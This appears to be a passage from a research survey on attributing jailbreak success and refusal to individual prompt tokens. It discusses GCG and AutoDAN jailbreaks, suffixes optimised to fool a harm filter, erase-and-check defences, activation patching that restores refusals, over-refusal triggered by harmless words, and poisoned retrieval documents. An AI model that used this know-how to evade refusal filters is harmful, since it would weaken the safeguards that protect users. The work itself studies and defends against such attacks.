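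In the three-token example, HETA would probably rank token 3 first, as the gradient does. If the model can only comply or refuse, the curvature term is about 0.18 for token 3 and 0.003 for each of the others, and the masking term is 0.17 and 0.001 respectively. Only a large difference in the attention term could reverse that order. Masking is an intervention, but masking one token at a time misses a redundant pair, as any single-token test does.

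Pramanik and colleagues nevertheless report large gains over nine other methods. One of their metrics, Soft-NC, measures how far the output shifts when the input is perturbed according to the token scores. On GPT-J 6B, HETA scored 10.3, 9.2 and 3.8 on three text-generation benchmarks, compared with best competing results of 2.05, 1.89 and 1.91. But HETA's scores already include the output shift from masking each token, which is close to what Soft-NC measures. Removing the curvature term lowered performance in their ablation tests, so masking doesn't account for all the gain.

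Pramanik and colleagues' other main result is harder to interpret. They built paragraphs from an irrelevant story followed by the evidence for a question, and subtracted the story's total score from the evidence's. They say the scores in each paragraph add up to one, so the result should lie between −1 and 1. The values they report for HETA range from 4.25 to 5.10, so the actual calculation must have differed from the description. The benchmarks also contain no jailbreaks, and they did not test whether HETA finds tokens that matter only in combination.

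## What happens when tokens are removed or replaced?

To test whether a jailbreak depends on a token, researchers change the token and judge the model's new reply. Different ways of changing the same token can give different results.

### Five ways to take out a token

Suppose a model answers the harmless prompt "You are a pirate. Explain the tides in one sentence." in pirate slang. We want to know whether the slang depends on the word "pirate".

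| Edit | New prompt | Question it answers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "You are a. Explain the tides…" | Does the slang survive without the token? | The grammar breaks, and every later token moves one position earlier |
| Padding | The original with a filler token in place of "pirate" | Does it survive if something else holds the token's place? | Models rarely see filler in the middle of a sentence |
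| Neutral substitute | "You are a teacher. Explain the tides…" | Does it need this word or would another of the same kind do? | The new word has effects of its own |
| Paraphrase of a span | "Answer as a buccaneer would. Explain the tides…" | Does it depend on the wording or on the meaning? | Many tokens change at once, and the meaning may change too |
| Soft removal | The original with the embedding of "pirate" shrunk | Does it depend on the size of the token's embedding? | No text produces the shrunken embedding |

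If deleting "pirate" ends the slang, the word may have been necessary. But deletion also leaves "You are a" unfinished, and the model might respond by asking for the missing word. The slang would then end because the sentence is broken, which shows little about the word itself. Replacing the word with padding keeps the later tokens in place, but software normally adds padding only to make prompts equally long and then hides it from the model. If the test leaves it visible, the model has to process a token it has rarely encountered in that position. A substitute word keeps the sentence fluent, but "teacher" may make the reply more formal, so trying several substitutes helps.

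A less obvious problem with soft removal is that shrinking an embedding almost to zero can have quite a different effect from setting it to zero. Llama models rescale each token's vector to a standard size before the first attention step, so that step receives almost the same vector whether the embedding has its full length or 30% of it. The shrinking matters only afterwards, when the model adds the step's output to the shrunken embedding and the original token counts for less in the sum. If the embedding is exactly zero, there is nothing to rescale, and the token's content disappears at once.

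A token is probably necessary if the jailbreak fails when the token is deleted, when it is replaced with padding, and when it is replaced with each of several other tokens. If the jailbreak fails only with padding, the padding itself is the more likely cause.

### Single tokens in optimised and fluent jailbreaks

Zhao, Li and Sun (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of causal methods in language-model security, took 500 GCG prompts and 500 AutoDAN prompts that had produced harmful answers. They replaced each token with padding, one at a time, and had GPT-4o judge the replies. The table gives the share of prompts in which at least one replacement made the jailbreak fail.

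| Model | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 73.4% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.8% | 31.4% |

These percentages are probably too high, because a prompt counts if any one of its tokens passes the test. Suppose an irrelevant edit makes a jailbreak fail 2% of the time because replies vary. A 40-token prompt then has a 55% chance of at least one failure even if none of its tokens is necessary. The difference between the two attacks is easier to believe, because AutoDAN prompts failed less often even though they are usually longer and so have more chances to fail by accident.

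Zhao and colleagues also calculated an effect for each token across prompts:

effect of token t = (successful jailbreaks containing t that fail when padding replaces t) / (successful jailbreaks containing t)

On LLaMA2-7B, the highest effects were close to 0.7 for GCG and at most 0.15 for AutoDAN. An effect of 0.7 means that replacing the token stopped 70% of the successful jailbreaks that contained it. The formula leaves out prompts that failed before any token was replaced, so it doesn't measure whether prompts containing the token succeed more often than others. A token found in only one successful jailbreak can score only 0 or 1, so rare tokens can reach the top of the list by chance.

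The top GCG tokens include "Sure" and pieces of the marker that closes the user's turn in Llama 2's chat template. That marker is in every prompt, jailbreak or not, so removing or replacing part of it may prevent a harmful answer simply because the model can no longer detect where the user's message ends. An optimised suffix can also contain an imitation of the marker, and those tokens are part of the attack. The effect measure doesn't distinguish these cases. To tell them apart, one could score each occurrence separately and make the same replacement in ordinary requests to see whether the model still answers normally.

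Zhao and colleagues take the low values for AutoDAN as a sign that these jailbreaks depend more on their overall meaning than on particular tokens. That is plausible, but redundancy, as in the three-token example, would give the same result. About a third of AutoDAN prompts had some token whose replacement stopped the jailbreak, but no token did so in more than 15% of the prompts containing it. Different prompts may therefore depend on different tokens, or on the same word in different roles, and averaging over prompts hides this.

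To detect jailbreaks, they used a measure that is faster to compute, the change in the logits of the first reply token. They summarised these changes with statistics such as the mean and spread, and trained a classifier on them to tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.80 to 0.87 for AutoDAN but only 0.43 to 0.60 for GCG. The faster measure thus worked worse on GCG, the attack with the larger judged effects. They suggest that the summary statistics hide a change caused by a single token. The measure also doesn't account for the direction of a change, so a token that changes how a compliant reply begins can score as highly as one that prevents a refusal. Even the faster measure took 2.9 to 4.4 seconds per prompt.

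### Erasing tokens until a filter objects

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) had already introduced a defence based on erasure, called erase-and-check. It removes parts of a prompt, runs a safety filter on each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags the original or any shortened version. Adding a 15-token suffix to a harmful request won't get it past this defence if the filter recognises the bare request as harmful, because one of the shortened versions is that request.

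This guarantee requires checking many more versions of the prompt when the added tokens could be anywhere. For a 200-token prompt and erasures of up to 20 tokens, a defence that erases only from the end has 20 versions to check, while one that erases any continuous span has 3,810. If the added tokens may be scattered, even a limit of three erased tokens gives more than 1.3 million versions.

Kumar and colleagues therefore tried three shortcuts. Their filter was DistilBERT, a small text classifier they had trained to recognise harmful prompts, and they adapted GCG to fool it with suffixes of up to 20 tokens. Without erasure, the filter missed every prompt with a 20-token suffix.

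| Shortcut | What it erases | Prompts detected |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Tokens from the end, trying 30% of the possible lengths | Over 90% |
| Greedy | The token whose deletion most raises the filter's harm score, up to nine times in a row | Over 94% |
| Gradient-guided | Tokens whose weights round to 0, after up to 100 gradient steps on one weight per token | 76% |

The gradient-guided version is a form of soft removal that gives each token its own weight and adjusts the weights to make the filter more likely to flag the prompt. It recomputes the gradient at every step, which should make it more reliable than a ranking from a single backward pass, but it still detected the fewest prompts. One possible reason is that the method rounds the weights before its final check, so a token that the filter may respond to at 60% strength is restored in full.

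The comparison somewhat disadvantages the gradient version. The random version erased tokens only from the end of the prompt, where the attack was, while the gradient version searched the whole prompt. The greedy version measured the true effect of deleting each remaining token before choosing one, so its choices were better informed but required far more runs of the filter per step.

The random version's success shows that these suffixes were fragile. Removing a 20-token suffix completely requires erasing exactly the last 20 tokens, and a random choice of six lengths out of 20 includes that length only 30% of the time. To detect over 90% of such prompts, the random version must also have succeeded after erasing only part of the suffix, and about six of the 20 lengths would have to work on average. Many different sets of erased tokens would therefore have exposed the request, and finding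 one such set is much easier than finding out which tokens matter most.

The experiments test whether the filter classifies a prompt as harmful, whereas a jailbreak depends on whether a chat model answers it. A token could cause DistilBERT to misclassify a harmful request without affecting whether the chat model refuses it.

### Jailbreaks with no suffix to erase

Most of this evidence comes from GCG, which adds its tokens in one block. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested erase-and-check on fluent jailbreaks such as role-plays and hypothetical scenarios. They ran 100 prompts, mostly from public sources, on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, and erased the last 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt (about 40, 118 or 198 tokens on average). The attack success rate was 13.16% at all three depths, compared with 13.33% without a defence. They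 conclude that the attack is not contained in any one continuous part of these prompts.

That conclusion is too strong, because they erased tokens only from the end. A role-play set up in the first half of a prompt would survive all of these erasures. They also defined a fluent jailbreak as one with no compact set of tokens whose removal would neutralise it. If the prompts meet that definition, finding no such set is unsurprising. It would be better to select prompts for fluency alone and then erase spans from the beginning and middle as well.

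Little of the data is informative, because four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without a defence, so almost all the successes came from Phi-4 and Granite 4.1. The average was also stable even though individual models changed. With the defence, the success rate fell from 56% to 43% on Granite and rose from 0% to 11% on DeepSeek-R1. A filter that only blocks prompts cannot raise the rate, so something else must have differed between the runs.

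It is also unclear what the success rate measures. Erase-and-check sends the shortened prompts to a filter, so a constant rate needn't mean that the chat model would still answer them. Pratap and colleagues report that for each of their 1,800 records, the shortened versions were either all safe or all unsafe. Only 283 records were in the unsafe group, including 91 of the roughly 237 successful jailbreaks. If "safe" describes the shortened prompts, the filter missed the other 146 or so jailbreaks at every depth, and the result describes the filter rather than the chat model. If "safe" describes the model's replies, erasing the end of the prompt stopped those 146 or so, and the conclusion is wrong for more than half of the successful jailbreaks.

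Their tests of rewriting are easier to interpret. A defence called Semantic Smoothing produces seven paraphrases, summaries or similar rewrites of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the replies. With it, the jailbreaks' success rate rose from 24% to 32% on Phi-4 and from 56% to 62.5% on Granite, so most of these jailbreaks didn't depend on their exact wording. A token in such a prompt can be unnecessary even if its meaning is essential, because other words can express that meaning.

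Another defence masks 30% of the tokens at random and has the model fill the gaps. The attack's success rate fell by half on Granite, to 28%, and rose to 36% on Phi-4, though the rise could be due to chance. The model may sometimes restore the role-play from the remaining text and sometimes leave out an important part. In either case, the effect of masking a token isn't purely the effect of removing it, because it also depends on how well the model can guess the token from the rest.

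### One word added or swapped

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, scored 71,583 words to estimate how much each one affects refusal. They first estimated a direction in Qwen3.5-4B's activations by appending pairs of harm-related and neutral words to prompts and averaging the difference in activations just before the reply. Then they appended each of the 71,583 words to 48 harmless prompts that the model tends to refuse, and scored the word by how far it moved the activations along that direction. They produced similar scores for seven other models of up to 27 billion parameters, using fewer prompts.

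To test the tables, the researchers appended 40 words per model, chosen from across the whole range of scores, to new prompts that the model refused about half the time. They sampled 20 replies to each prompt. In Qwen3.5-4B, words in the top 1% of the table raised the refusal rate by 36.7 percentage points, and words in the bottom 1% lowered it by 16.5. The rank correlation between a word's score and its effect on refusal was 0.92 for this model and between 0.54 and 0.96 for the others.

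This is good evidence that adding one word can affect refusal. It doesn't show that refusal of a prompt already containing the word depends on it, since other words in the prompt may have the same effect. An added word can also change the request. When Zhang and colleagues appended some of the highest-scoring words to harmless prompts, the model treated the word as part of the request in 98.6% of the resulting refusals. The effect also depends on where the word is added. In a separate experiment on 321 harmful prompts, adding a harm-related word raised Qwen3.5-4B's refusal rate by 32 points at the start of the prompt, 18 in the middle and 30 at the end.

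Their replacement experiment comes closer to testing whether high-scoring words are necessary for refusal. In each of about 250 harmless prompts from an over-refusal benchmark, they replaced the highest-scoring word with a synonym that had no association with harm. As a control, they replaced the word whose score was closest to zero. Refusal fell by 5 to 29 points across the eight models, compared with 1 to 5 points for the control. The score therefore identified words that mattered to refusal in these prompts, since replacing a word had little effect by itself.

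The table was much less useful for predicting the size of the effect. Its scores are averages from other prompts, and the difference in score between a word and its synonym was almost unrelated to the change in refusal on individual prompts, with rank correlations between −0.05 and 0.16. The shift that the replacement caused in the actual prompt was a better predictor, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.80.

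Some of the fall in refusal came from changing the request. Zhang and colleagues had two other language models check whether the edited prompts still asked for the same thing. The stricter one accepted only 33% of the replacements for high-scoring words and the more lenient one 53%, whereas both accepted more than 80% of the control replacements. So synonyms that look neutral often change the request, especially when they replace high-scoring words, which are the ones researchers most want to test. Among the edits that both models accepted, replacing the high-scoring word still lowered refusal by 5 to 20 points.

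### From a ranking to a test

Suppose that a gradient has ranked the tokens of a 200-token jailbreak. Testing only the top 20 reduces the number of edited prompts considerably:

| Tokens removed together | All 200 tokens | Top 20 only |
|---|---|---|
| One | 200 | 20 |
| Two | 19,900 | 190 |
| Three | 1,313,400 | 1,140 |

With ten replies per edited prompt, testing every single token and every pair takes 201,000 replies for the full prompt and 2,100 for the shortlist. The original prompt also needs repeated runs, because a jailbreak that works 70% of the time will fail in about three of ten runs without any edit. Selecting prompts because they succeeded once will also include some that succeeded by chance.

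The test then needs a comparison with random sets of tokens that are the same size as the top-ranked set and come from similar positions. If the five top-ranked tokens are all in a suffix, the random sets should come from the suffix too. The random baseline for Token Highlighter did not have this restriction. If the ranking is no better than chance, the top-ranked set has a 1 in 20 probability of doing more damage than every one of 19 random sets, so at least 19 random sets are needed for a significant result at the usual 5% level.

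A judge has to read the whole response. After an edit, the model may still give a harmful answer, or it may refuse, produce nonsense, or give a harmless answer because the request has become harmless. The jailbreak has failed in the last three cases, but only a refusal suggests that the missing token was helping to prevent refusal. Deleting the name of the dangerous object from a request makes nearly any jailbreak fail, so the name counts as necessary under the definition, but that doesn't explain how the jailbreak works. A first-token proxy can't reliably separate these outcomes, and neither can a judge that checks only for harm. The judge that Zhang and colleagues used has a different weakness, because it counts a reply as a refusal even if the model declines and then supplies the harmful content.

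Testing 210 edits at a 5% error rate would produce about ten false positives, so any token or pair that seems to matter should be tested again with fresh replies. Repeating the most important results with a different kind of edit, such as substitution instead of deletion, also helps.

These tests check only the shortlist. To estimate what the ranking missed, a researcher can choose 30 of the other 180 tokens at random and remove them one at a time. If all 30 are unnecessary, up to 15 of the 180 could still be necessary at 95% confidence. These 30 edits, the top-ranked set and the 19 random sets bring the total to 260 edited prompts, or 2,600 replies, still a small fraction of 201,000.

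Redundant pairs of low-ranked tokens are harder to find. Removing a random half of the 180 tokens removes a given pair about a quarter of the time, so 11 such sets give a 95% chance of removing the pair at least once. But a prompt that has lost half its tokens may fail for many other reasons. Removing 18 tokens at a time keeps the text more readable but requires more than 300 sets for the same chance.

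## How closely do gradient estimates match measured changes inside the model?

Activation patching measures the output changes that a gradient only predicts, so researchers can use it to check gradient estimates inside the model. Kumar and Ahuja do this for successful jailbreaks with LOCA, a method that ranks possible changes by the position-by-position score described earlier.

### How LOCA restores a refusal

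LOCA starts from a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version of it that the model answers. It then searches for a few changes to the jailbreak's activations that make the model refuse again. Each change copies something from the refused request, so the tokens of the two prompts must first be matched.

The template tokens after the user's text are the same in both prompts, and LOCA pairs them one to one. The user's text usually differs in length, so LOCA stretches or compresses the refused request to match the jailbreak's length. If the request has 12 tokens and the jailbreak has 600, LOCA pairs each request token with 50 consecutive jailbreak tokens, regardless of their meaning.

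A sparse autoencoder supplies the directions along which LOCA makes changes. For a feature with direction v, scaled to length one, the patch at a given position is

h_new = h + ((h′ − h) · v) v

where h is the jailbreak's activation and h′ is the matching one from the refused request. If h = (1, 2), h′ = (4, 0) and v = (1, 0), the patched activation is (4, 2), so only the part along v changes. As before, D is the KL divergence between the first-token probabilities for the two prompts. If its gradient at this position is (−0.5, 3), the patch should lower D by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, to first order.

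The autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B has more than 125,000 features per layer, so a jailbreak of several hundred tokens allows tens of millions of patches at each layer. LOCA estimates all their effects from one gradient and makes the patch predicted to lower D the most. Then it runs the patched model, recomputes the gradient and re-ranks the remaining patches. Choosing 20 patches this way takes about seven seconds.

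Kumar and Ahuja tested LOCA on jailbreaks from a collection of 10,800 prompts made with 35 methods. They counted a refusal as restored once the most likely first token of the model's response matched that of its response to the refused request.

| Model | Layer by which LOCA generally restored refusal | Average number of patches |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 6 to 8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 12 |
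| Qwen3-8B | 22 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 36 | 9 |

Two earlier methods, adapted to the same task, often failed even after 20 patches. One was the refusal gradient of Lee, Breck and Arditi, which they designed for adding a feature at every token. The comparison favours LOCA because it chooses patches to reduce D, which the tests measure along with the first token. Kumar and Ahuja also had a classifier judge complete replies for 50 Llama jailbreaks, and LOCA again left fewer harmful answers than either earlier method. But they ran that check after all 20 patches, so the figure of about six is based on the first token alone.

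### Why the ranking has to be recomputed

Kumar and Ahuja tested two simpler versions of LOCA on Gemma-2-2B, both of which ranked the patches only once. One averaged the gradient over all tokens, and the other kept a separate gradient for each token. The full method did better than both on every measure.

The second comparison is more relevant to prompt rankings, since Token Highlighter also ranks tokens once and then shrinks a quarter of them together. Both versions in that comparison choose the same first patch because nothing has changed yet, so re-ranking helps only from the second patch onwards. The result therefore doesn't count against the top item in a ranking computed once, but it does suggest that lower-ranked items are a poor guide to what to change next.

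The three-token example with the tanh term shows why. Removing token 1 raises the slope for token 2 from 0.016 to 0.85, and a new ranking would reflect this. But re-ranking doesn't help find token 1 in the first place.

In one of Kumar and Ahuja's worked cases, the jailbreak was a long role-play around a request about illegal firearms, and LOCA patched layer 3 of Llama five times. D was 4.03 after the first patch and then fell to 2.71, 0.99, 0.77 and 0.40. The third patch lowered D by 1.72, more than the 1.32 from the second, although LOCA had predicted that the second would be the best available at the time. Either the second patch made the third more effective or the estimates had ranked the two in the wrong order.

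### Predicted and measured effects

Kumar and Ahuja compared the predicted and actual changes in D for 28,000 patches in Llama-3.1-8B, with 20 patches for each of 200 jailbreaks at each of seven layers from layer 3 to layer 27. The correlation was 0.809, so a straight-line fit to the predictions accounts for about 65% of the variation in the actual changes. The errors were largest at layer 3 and much smaller by layer 7.

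This is good agreement for an estimate that takes so little compute, but it is limited evidence about rankings. The paper doesn't explain how the 20 patches were chosen. LOCA's limit is also 20, so they were probably the patches LOCA selected. If so, the test covers changes with large predicted effects and can't show how many effective changes the gradient missed.

Pooling the jailbreaks can also hide bad rankings. Suppose the predicted falls in D are 3.0, 2.8 and 2.6 for three patches to one prompt, and the actual falls are 2.6, 2.8 and 3.0. For a second prompt, the predictions are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the actual falls are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The correlation over all six patches is 0.98, yet the predicted order is reversed within each prompt. Real errors are unlikely to be this extreme, but a pooled correlation doesn't measure the order within a prompt, which is what a ranking is meant to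 give.

The 0.809 figure does not measure the accuracy of a prompt-token ranking. Input embeddings come even earlier than layer 3, where the errors were largest, so applying the figure to them is an inference, and the errors there are probably larger still. Removing a token is also a bigger change, because it replaces the token's whole embedding, while LOCA alters an activation along a few directions. LOCA's estimate also takes account of the direction of the change, which the influence score ignores.

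Results on other tasks vary widely. Zhang and Wang measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. For Llama-3.1-8B, the error was about 20% on two tasks (working out which person a sentence refers to and comparing numbers) and 53% on recalling facts. The gradient estimates were often better at ordering components than at estimating the sizes of their effects. In Gemma-2-2B, the error on recalling facts was 52%, but the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.72, so about 86% of pairs of components were in the right order. The lowest rank correlation was 0.35, in Pythia-410M, where about two thirds of pairs were in the right order. Individual components can still be badly misranked. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by gradient, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

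*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.089) between estimated and measured effects in π0.5, a model that controls robots. For one type of change, the estimate had the wrong sign. The estimates matched the measurements better in early layers than in later ones, the reverse of the pattern in Llama. That pattern may therefore not be general, which makes the inference about input embeddings less certain. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), a study of refusal, also warns that an estimate can have the opposite sign to the true effect. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), whether first-order estimates are adequate is still an open problem. The paper also cites AtP*'s finding that these estimates miss saturated attention.

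Gradient estimates with sizeable errors can still make a good shortlist. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) used gradients to decide which neurons to test in Gemma-2-9B, whose layers have up to 14,336 neurons each. Testing a few hundred per layer, mostly those with the largest estimates, was enough to find nearly all of the ten with the largest effects. Attackers who optimise jailbreaks likewise use gradients only to shortlist token changes, which they then test by running the model.

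On a single prompt, many of the errors have the same sign, so Zhang, Zheng and Wang measured a representative sample of neurons, took the median error and added it to the estimates for all the untested ones. This lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to test only the neurons with the largest estimates. When they took the median error from the top-ranked neurons instead, the results got worse in eight of nine settings.

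If prompt tokens behave like model components, testing a sample from across the ranking could also help correct the scores of the untested tokens, though none of the tasks studied involved refusal. The correction adds the same amount to the estimate for every untested component, so it doesn't change their order by signed score.

### Do the patched positions identify the important tokens?

Kumar and Ahuja found evidence against reading LOCA's list of patches as a list of the tokens that made the jailbreak work. When they paired the jailbreak's tokens with randomly chosen tokens from the refused request, LOCA worked about as well on Llama. They suggest that most tokens of the refused request carry similar safety information by that point, so it matters little which one supplies the patch.

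The patches therefore seem to work by bringing in information from a refused request. They show that a change at a given position is enough to restore the refusal, but not that the jailbreak's own token at that position had been preventing it.

The positions LOCA patches also change with depth. At layer 3 of Llama, it mostly patched the user's text, without strongly favouring words or punctuation. By layer 15, it had shifted towards template tokens and punctuation. Part of that shift comes from Kumar and Ahuja counting every template token as punctuation. But it makes sense that information from the whole prompt would have collected near the end by the middle layers.

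In the firearms example, only one of the five patches at layer 3 fell on a piece of a word, while two fell on punctuation marks and two on template tokens. At layer 11, two patches were enough, one on a template token and one on a punctuation mark, both at positions LOCA had also patched at layer 3. A full stop that ranks high here probably matters because of the sentence it closes, so deleting it from the text might have no effect.

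The features are also hard to interpret. The first patch at layer 11 strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, which is consistent with the patch restoring refusal. But the last patch at layer 3 strengthened a feature that usually responds to harmless questions, and Kumar and Ahuja say they have probably misinterpreted this feature.

### When the first word is misleading

LOCA depends on the refused and jailbroken replies starting differently. Kumar and Ahuja found that the two replies began with the same word in 102 of 1,018 cases for Llama (10.0%) and 82 of 1,504 for Gemma-2-2B (5.5%). In these cases, D can be close to zero before LOCA changes anything, leaving little for the gradient to account for. If the first tokens also match, the test counts the jailbreak as refused from the start.

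These failures occur mostly in a few kinds of jailbreak. In one example, the model declined in its first sentence and then gave the harmful answer under a second heading. In another, the prompt asked for a numbered set of writing exercises, so the reply opened with the Roman numeral "I", the same token as the "I" of "I cannot", and gave the harmful answer in the second exercise. Both replies would have counted as refusals under a gradient for an opening "I".

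The first-token proxy works much better on plain requests, as the figures from Epifantsev and colleagues showed. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) reports an even clearer split for Qwen2.5-Omni, in which all 300 refusals began with "I'm" and none of the 180 compliant answers began with "I". The study still evaluated longer replies separately, because controlling the first token's logits doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour. The proxy is least reliable on jailbreaks that dictate how the reply should begin, so an average error rate over all prompts understates the error on those jailbreaks.

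### Where the refusal signal sits

A patch can also show which positions carry enough information to cause a refusal. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of prompts that differed in one key word, such as requests about making a bomb and making a cake. They copied activations from the harmful prompt into the harmless one and checked whether the model refused. They counted only full refusals because some patches made the model begin with "I'm" but continue with "happy".

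Patches at the harmful word worked even in shallow layers. Patches at the next token, which Hu, Wang and colleagues call the refusal onset, had almost no effect in shallow layers but a strong effect in the middle of the network. In Llama-3.2-3B, patching three adjacent layers at the onset caused refusals in more than 60% of cases at best, compared with about 30% at the final token. When they patched six tokens at a time, patching at the final position was about as effective as patching at the onset. The test prompts were short, so a six-token window at the end often included the onset.

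These experiments used 160 pairs of prompts and no jailbreaks. They show that activations at the onset can cause a refusal, but Hu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't identify the components a refusal needs. They argue that a suffix can hide the refusal signal at the end of a prompt but can't erase it at earlier positions, because no position receives information from later tokens. This is correct for a suffix, but a role-play placed before the request can change the activations at every position after it, including the harmful word.

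A comparison of two detectors on Llama-3.1-8B is offered as evidence that jailbreaks suppress the final signal. The detector that examines activations across the prompt flagged 85.4% of GCG prompts, while the one that reads a fixed direction at the final token flagged only 0.4%. But the final-token detector also flagged just 13.3% of plain harmful requests, nearly all of which Llama refuses. Llama also withheld a harmful answer for 88.3% of the GCG prompts without any defence. Because the final-token detector misses so many requests that Llama refuses, its low rate on GCG prompts can't show that the attack removed the refusal signal.

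In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, on model activations at the final token of ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe detected 95.0% of new harmful requests, but only 72.2% when they were wrapped in a jailbreak template. On OLMo3-7B, detection fell from 95.0% to 63.6%.

Doda then applied the same probes to earlier tokens. In every missed jailbreak where Doda could find the original request word for word, the probe fired somewhere within the request. For Llama, the peak score within the request averaged 0.998, compared with 0.174 at the final token. But Doda could find the request word for word in only 35% to 55% of the missed jailbreaks, depending on the model.

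A high probe score at one token is also almost no evidence of harm, even when the token belongs to a harmful request. When Doda used the highest token score in each prompt, the probes flagged every jailbreak and every harmless prompt from XSTest. For Llama, the average peak on those harmless prompts was also 0.998.

The sequence of activations is more informative than any single peak. Doda fitted simple statistical models of how activations change from token to token in ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. On Llama, this method caught 236 of the 250 jailbreaks that the probe had missed and reduced false alarms on XSTest from 23.0% to 9.5%. So activations before the final token contain information that distinguishes these jailbreaks from harmless prompts, although a probe can't show whether that information affects the model's reply.

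The model predicts the first word of its reply at the final position of the prompt, so information about harm at an earlier token affects that word only if attention carries it forward. A jailbreak could leave the information in place but block its transfer. The harmful word and the blocking text would then affect the reply in opposite directions. Both could receive high influence scores, and because the scores are unsigned, they would not show this difference.

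## How reliable are the rankings across prompts, models and scoring methods?

A token ranking is easiest to check when the tokens that should rank highest are already known. For jailbreaks they rarely are, so researchers have mostly tested token scores on other material, including harmless requests that contain an alarming word and documents in which an attacker has planted a false answer. When the correct ranking is unknown, they remove or replace text and compare the effect with the scores.

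### Words that look like triggers

Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, built XSB, a set of 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts. The safe ones only sound dangerous, like a question about how to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights. Each prompt is labelled with the key words that might cause a refusal. They scored the prompt tokens for Llama-3.1-8B with three methods and measured how well the highlighted tokens matched the labelled words.

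| Method | What it measures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | A token's average effect over many combinations of the other tokens | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients | The gradient added up along a path from a baseline input | 0.76 |
| Feature ablation | The change in output when one token is masked | 0.71 |

These figures measure agreement with people's expectations, which research on explanations calls plausibility. Faithfulness, by contrast, is how far the highlighted words account for the output. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) calls this distinction foundational and warns that persuasive explanations may not reflect how a model arrived at its response.

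Feature ablation agrees least with the labels, although it is the only one of the three methods that directly measures what happens when a single token is missing from the actual prompt. The labels may include words that had no effect, or the prompts may contain redundant words. Suppose either "kill" or "bury" is enough to make a model refuse "How do I kill and bury a zombie in this game?" Masking one word leaves the other, so ablation scores both at 0. SHAP averages each word's effect over the two orders in which the words could be added. Each word causes the refusal when added first and has no effect when added second, so each scores 0.5. An annotator who labels both words would agree with SHAP, and removing both would indeed prevent the refusal. We can't tell from the accuracy figures which explanation is right.

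The labels are also a poor guide to what makes this model refuse. Llama-3.1-8B answered 91.6% of the safe prompts, so in most of them the labelled word did not trigger a refusal. It refused only about 29 of the 340, which is a small sample for studying what causes its refusals.

Yuan and colleagues then tried to prevent refusals by using the words that SHAP highlighted. Telling the model to ignore those words raised compliance with safe prompts from 91.6% to 93.0%, or about five more prompts. Having a language model rephrase the request raised compliance from the same baseline to 98.7%, or about 24 more prompts. Rephrasing can change any part of a request, so its larger effect is weak evidence about the highlighted words. Neither test has a control that targets other words, and neither uses the highlights from integrated gradients.

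Words that don't seem alarming can also lead a model to refuse. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o rewrote harmful requests from the refusal training data, removing the harmful content and keeping the rest. A request about breaking into an office filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it and retrieving documents legally. Before the training, a version of Llama 3 with its refusals removed refused 3.6% of the rewritten requests. After training only on refusals, it refused all of them. When ordinary helpful answers carried 80% of the training weight, it refused 71.4%.

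Some of this increase occurred because the model had become ready to refuse almost anything, however it was worded. After one training run that included ordinary helpful answers, the same model also refused 95.75% of a set of grade-school maths problems. Comparing different wordings within one trained model is more informative about the effect of wording. Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned-up requests in three steps, each further from the original. The refusal rate fell from 71.4% to 70.6%, then 64.3%, then 45.4%. In a Llama 2 model trained slightly differently, it fell from 66.9% to 31.7% over the same steps. The refusals therefore depended partly on harmless wording that the requests shared with the training data.

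Xue and colleagues changed whole requests, so they can't say which words were responsible. But their result shows a problem with scoring rankings against labelled trigger words. If "filing cabinet" makes a model more likely to refuse, a ranking that puts it near the top is correct, but a benchmark like XSB would count that placement as a mistake.

### Planted answers

The most direct test of Token Highlighter's influence score against known answers comes from question answering. Many systems look up documents related to a user's question and add them to the prompt. An attacker can plant documents that all support the same false answer. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes TRACE, a detector for this attack. One co-author also helped develop Token Highlighter.

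TRACE scores the tokens in each retrieved document separately, using the gradient norm for the target reply "Yes, the answer is:". It discards punctuation, common words such as "the", and words from the question, then takes the five highest-scoring tokens that remain. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and keeps the phrases that recur in enough documents. In a second round, each surviving phrase becomes the target reply. TRACE raises an alarm if the phrase's own tokens rank in the top three in enough documents.

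The tests used six models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, including Qwen-3.5-4B, which is newer than any model in the published tests of Token Highlighter. For each question, the attacker wrote five documents and the system retrieved five. With fairly low recurrence thresholds, TRACE reported at least one token from the planted answer in about 90% of cases on two sets of questions and in over 70% on a third.

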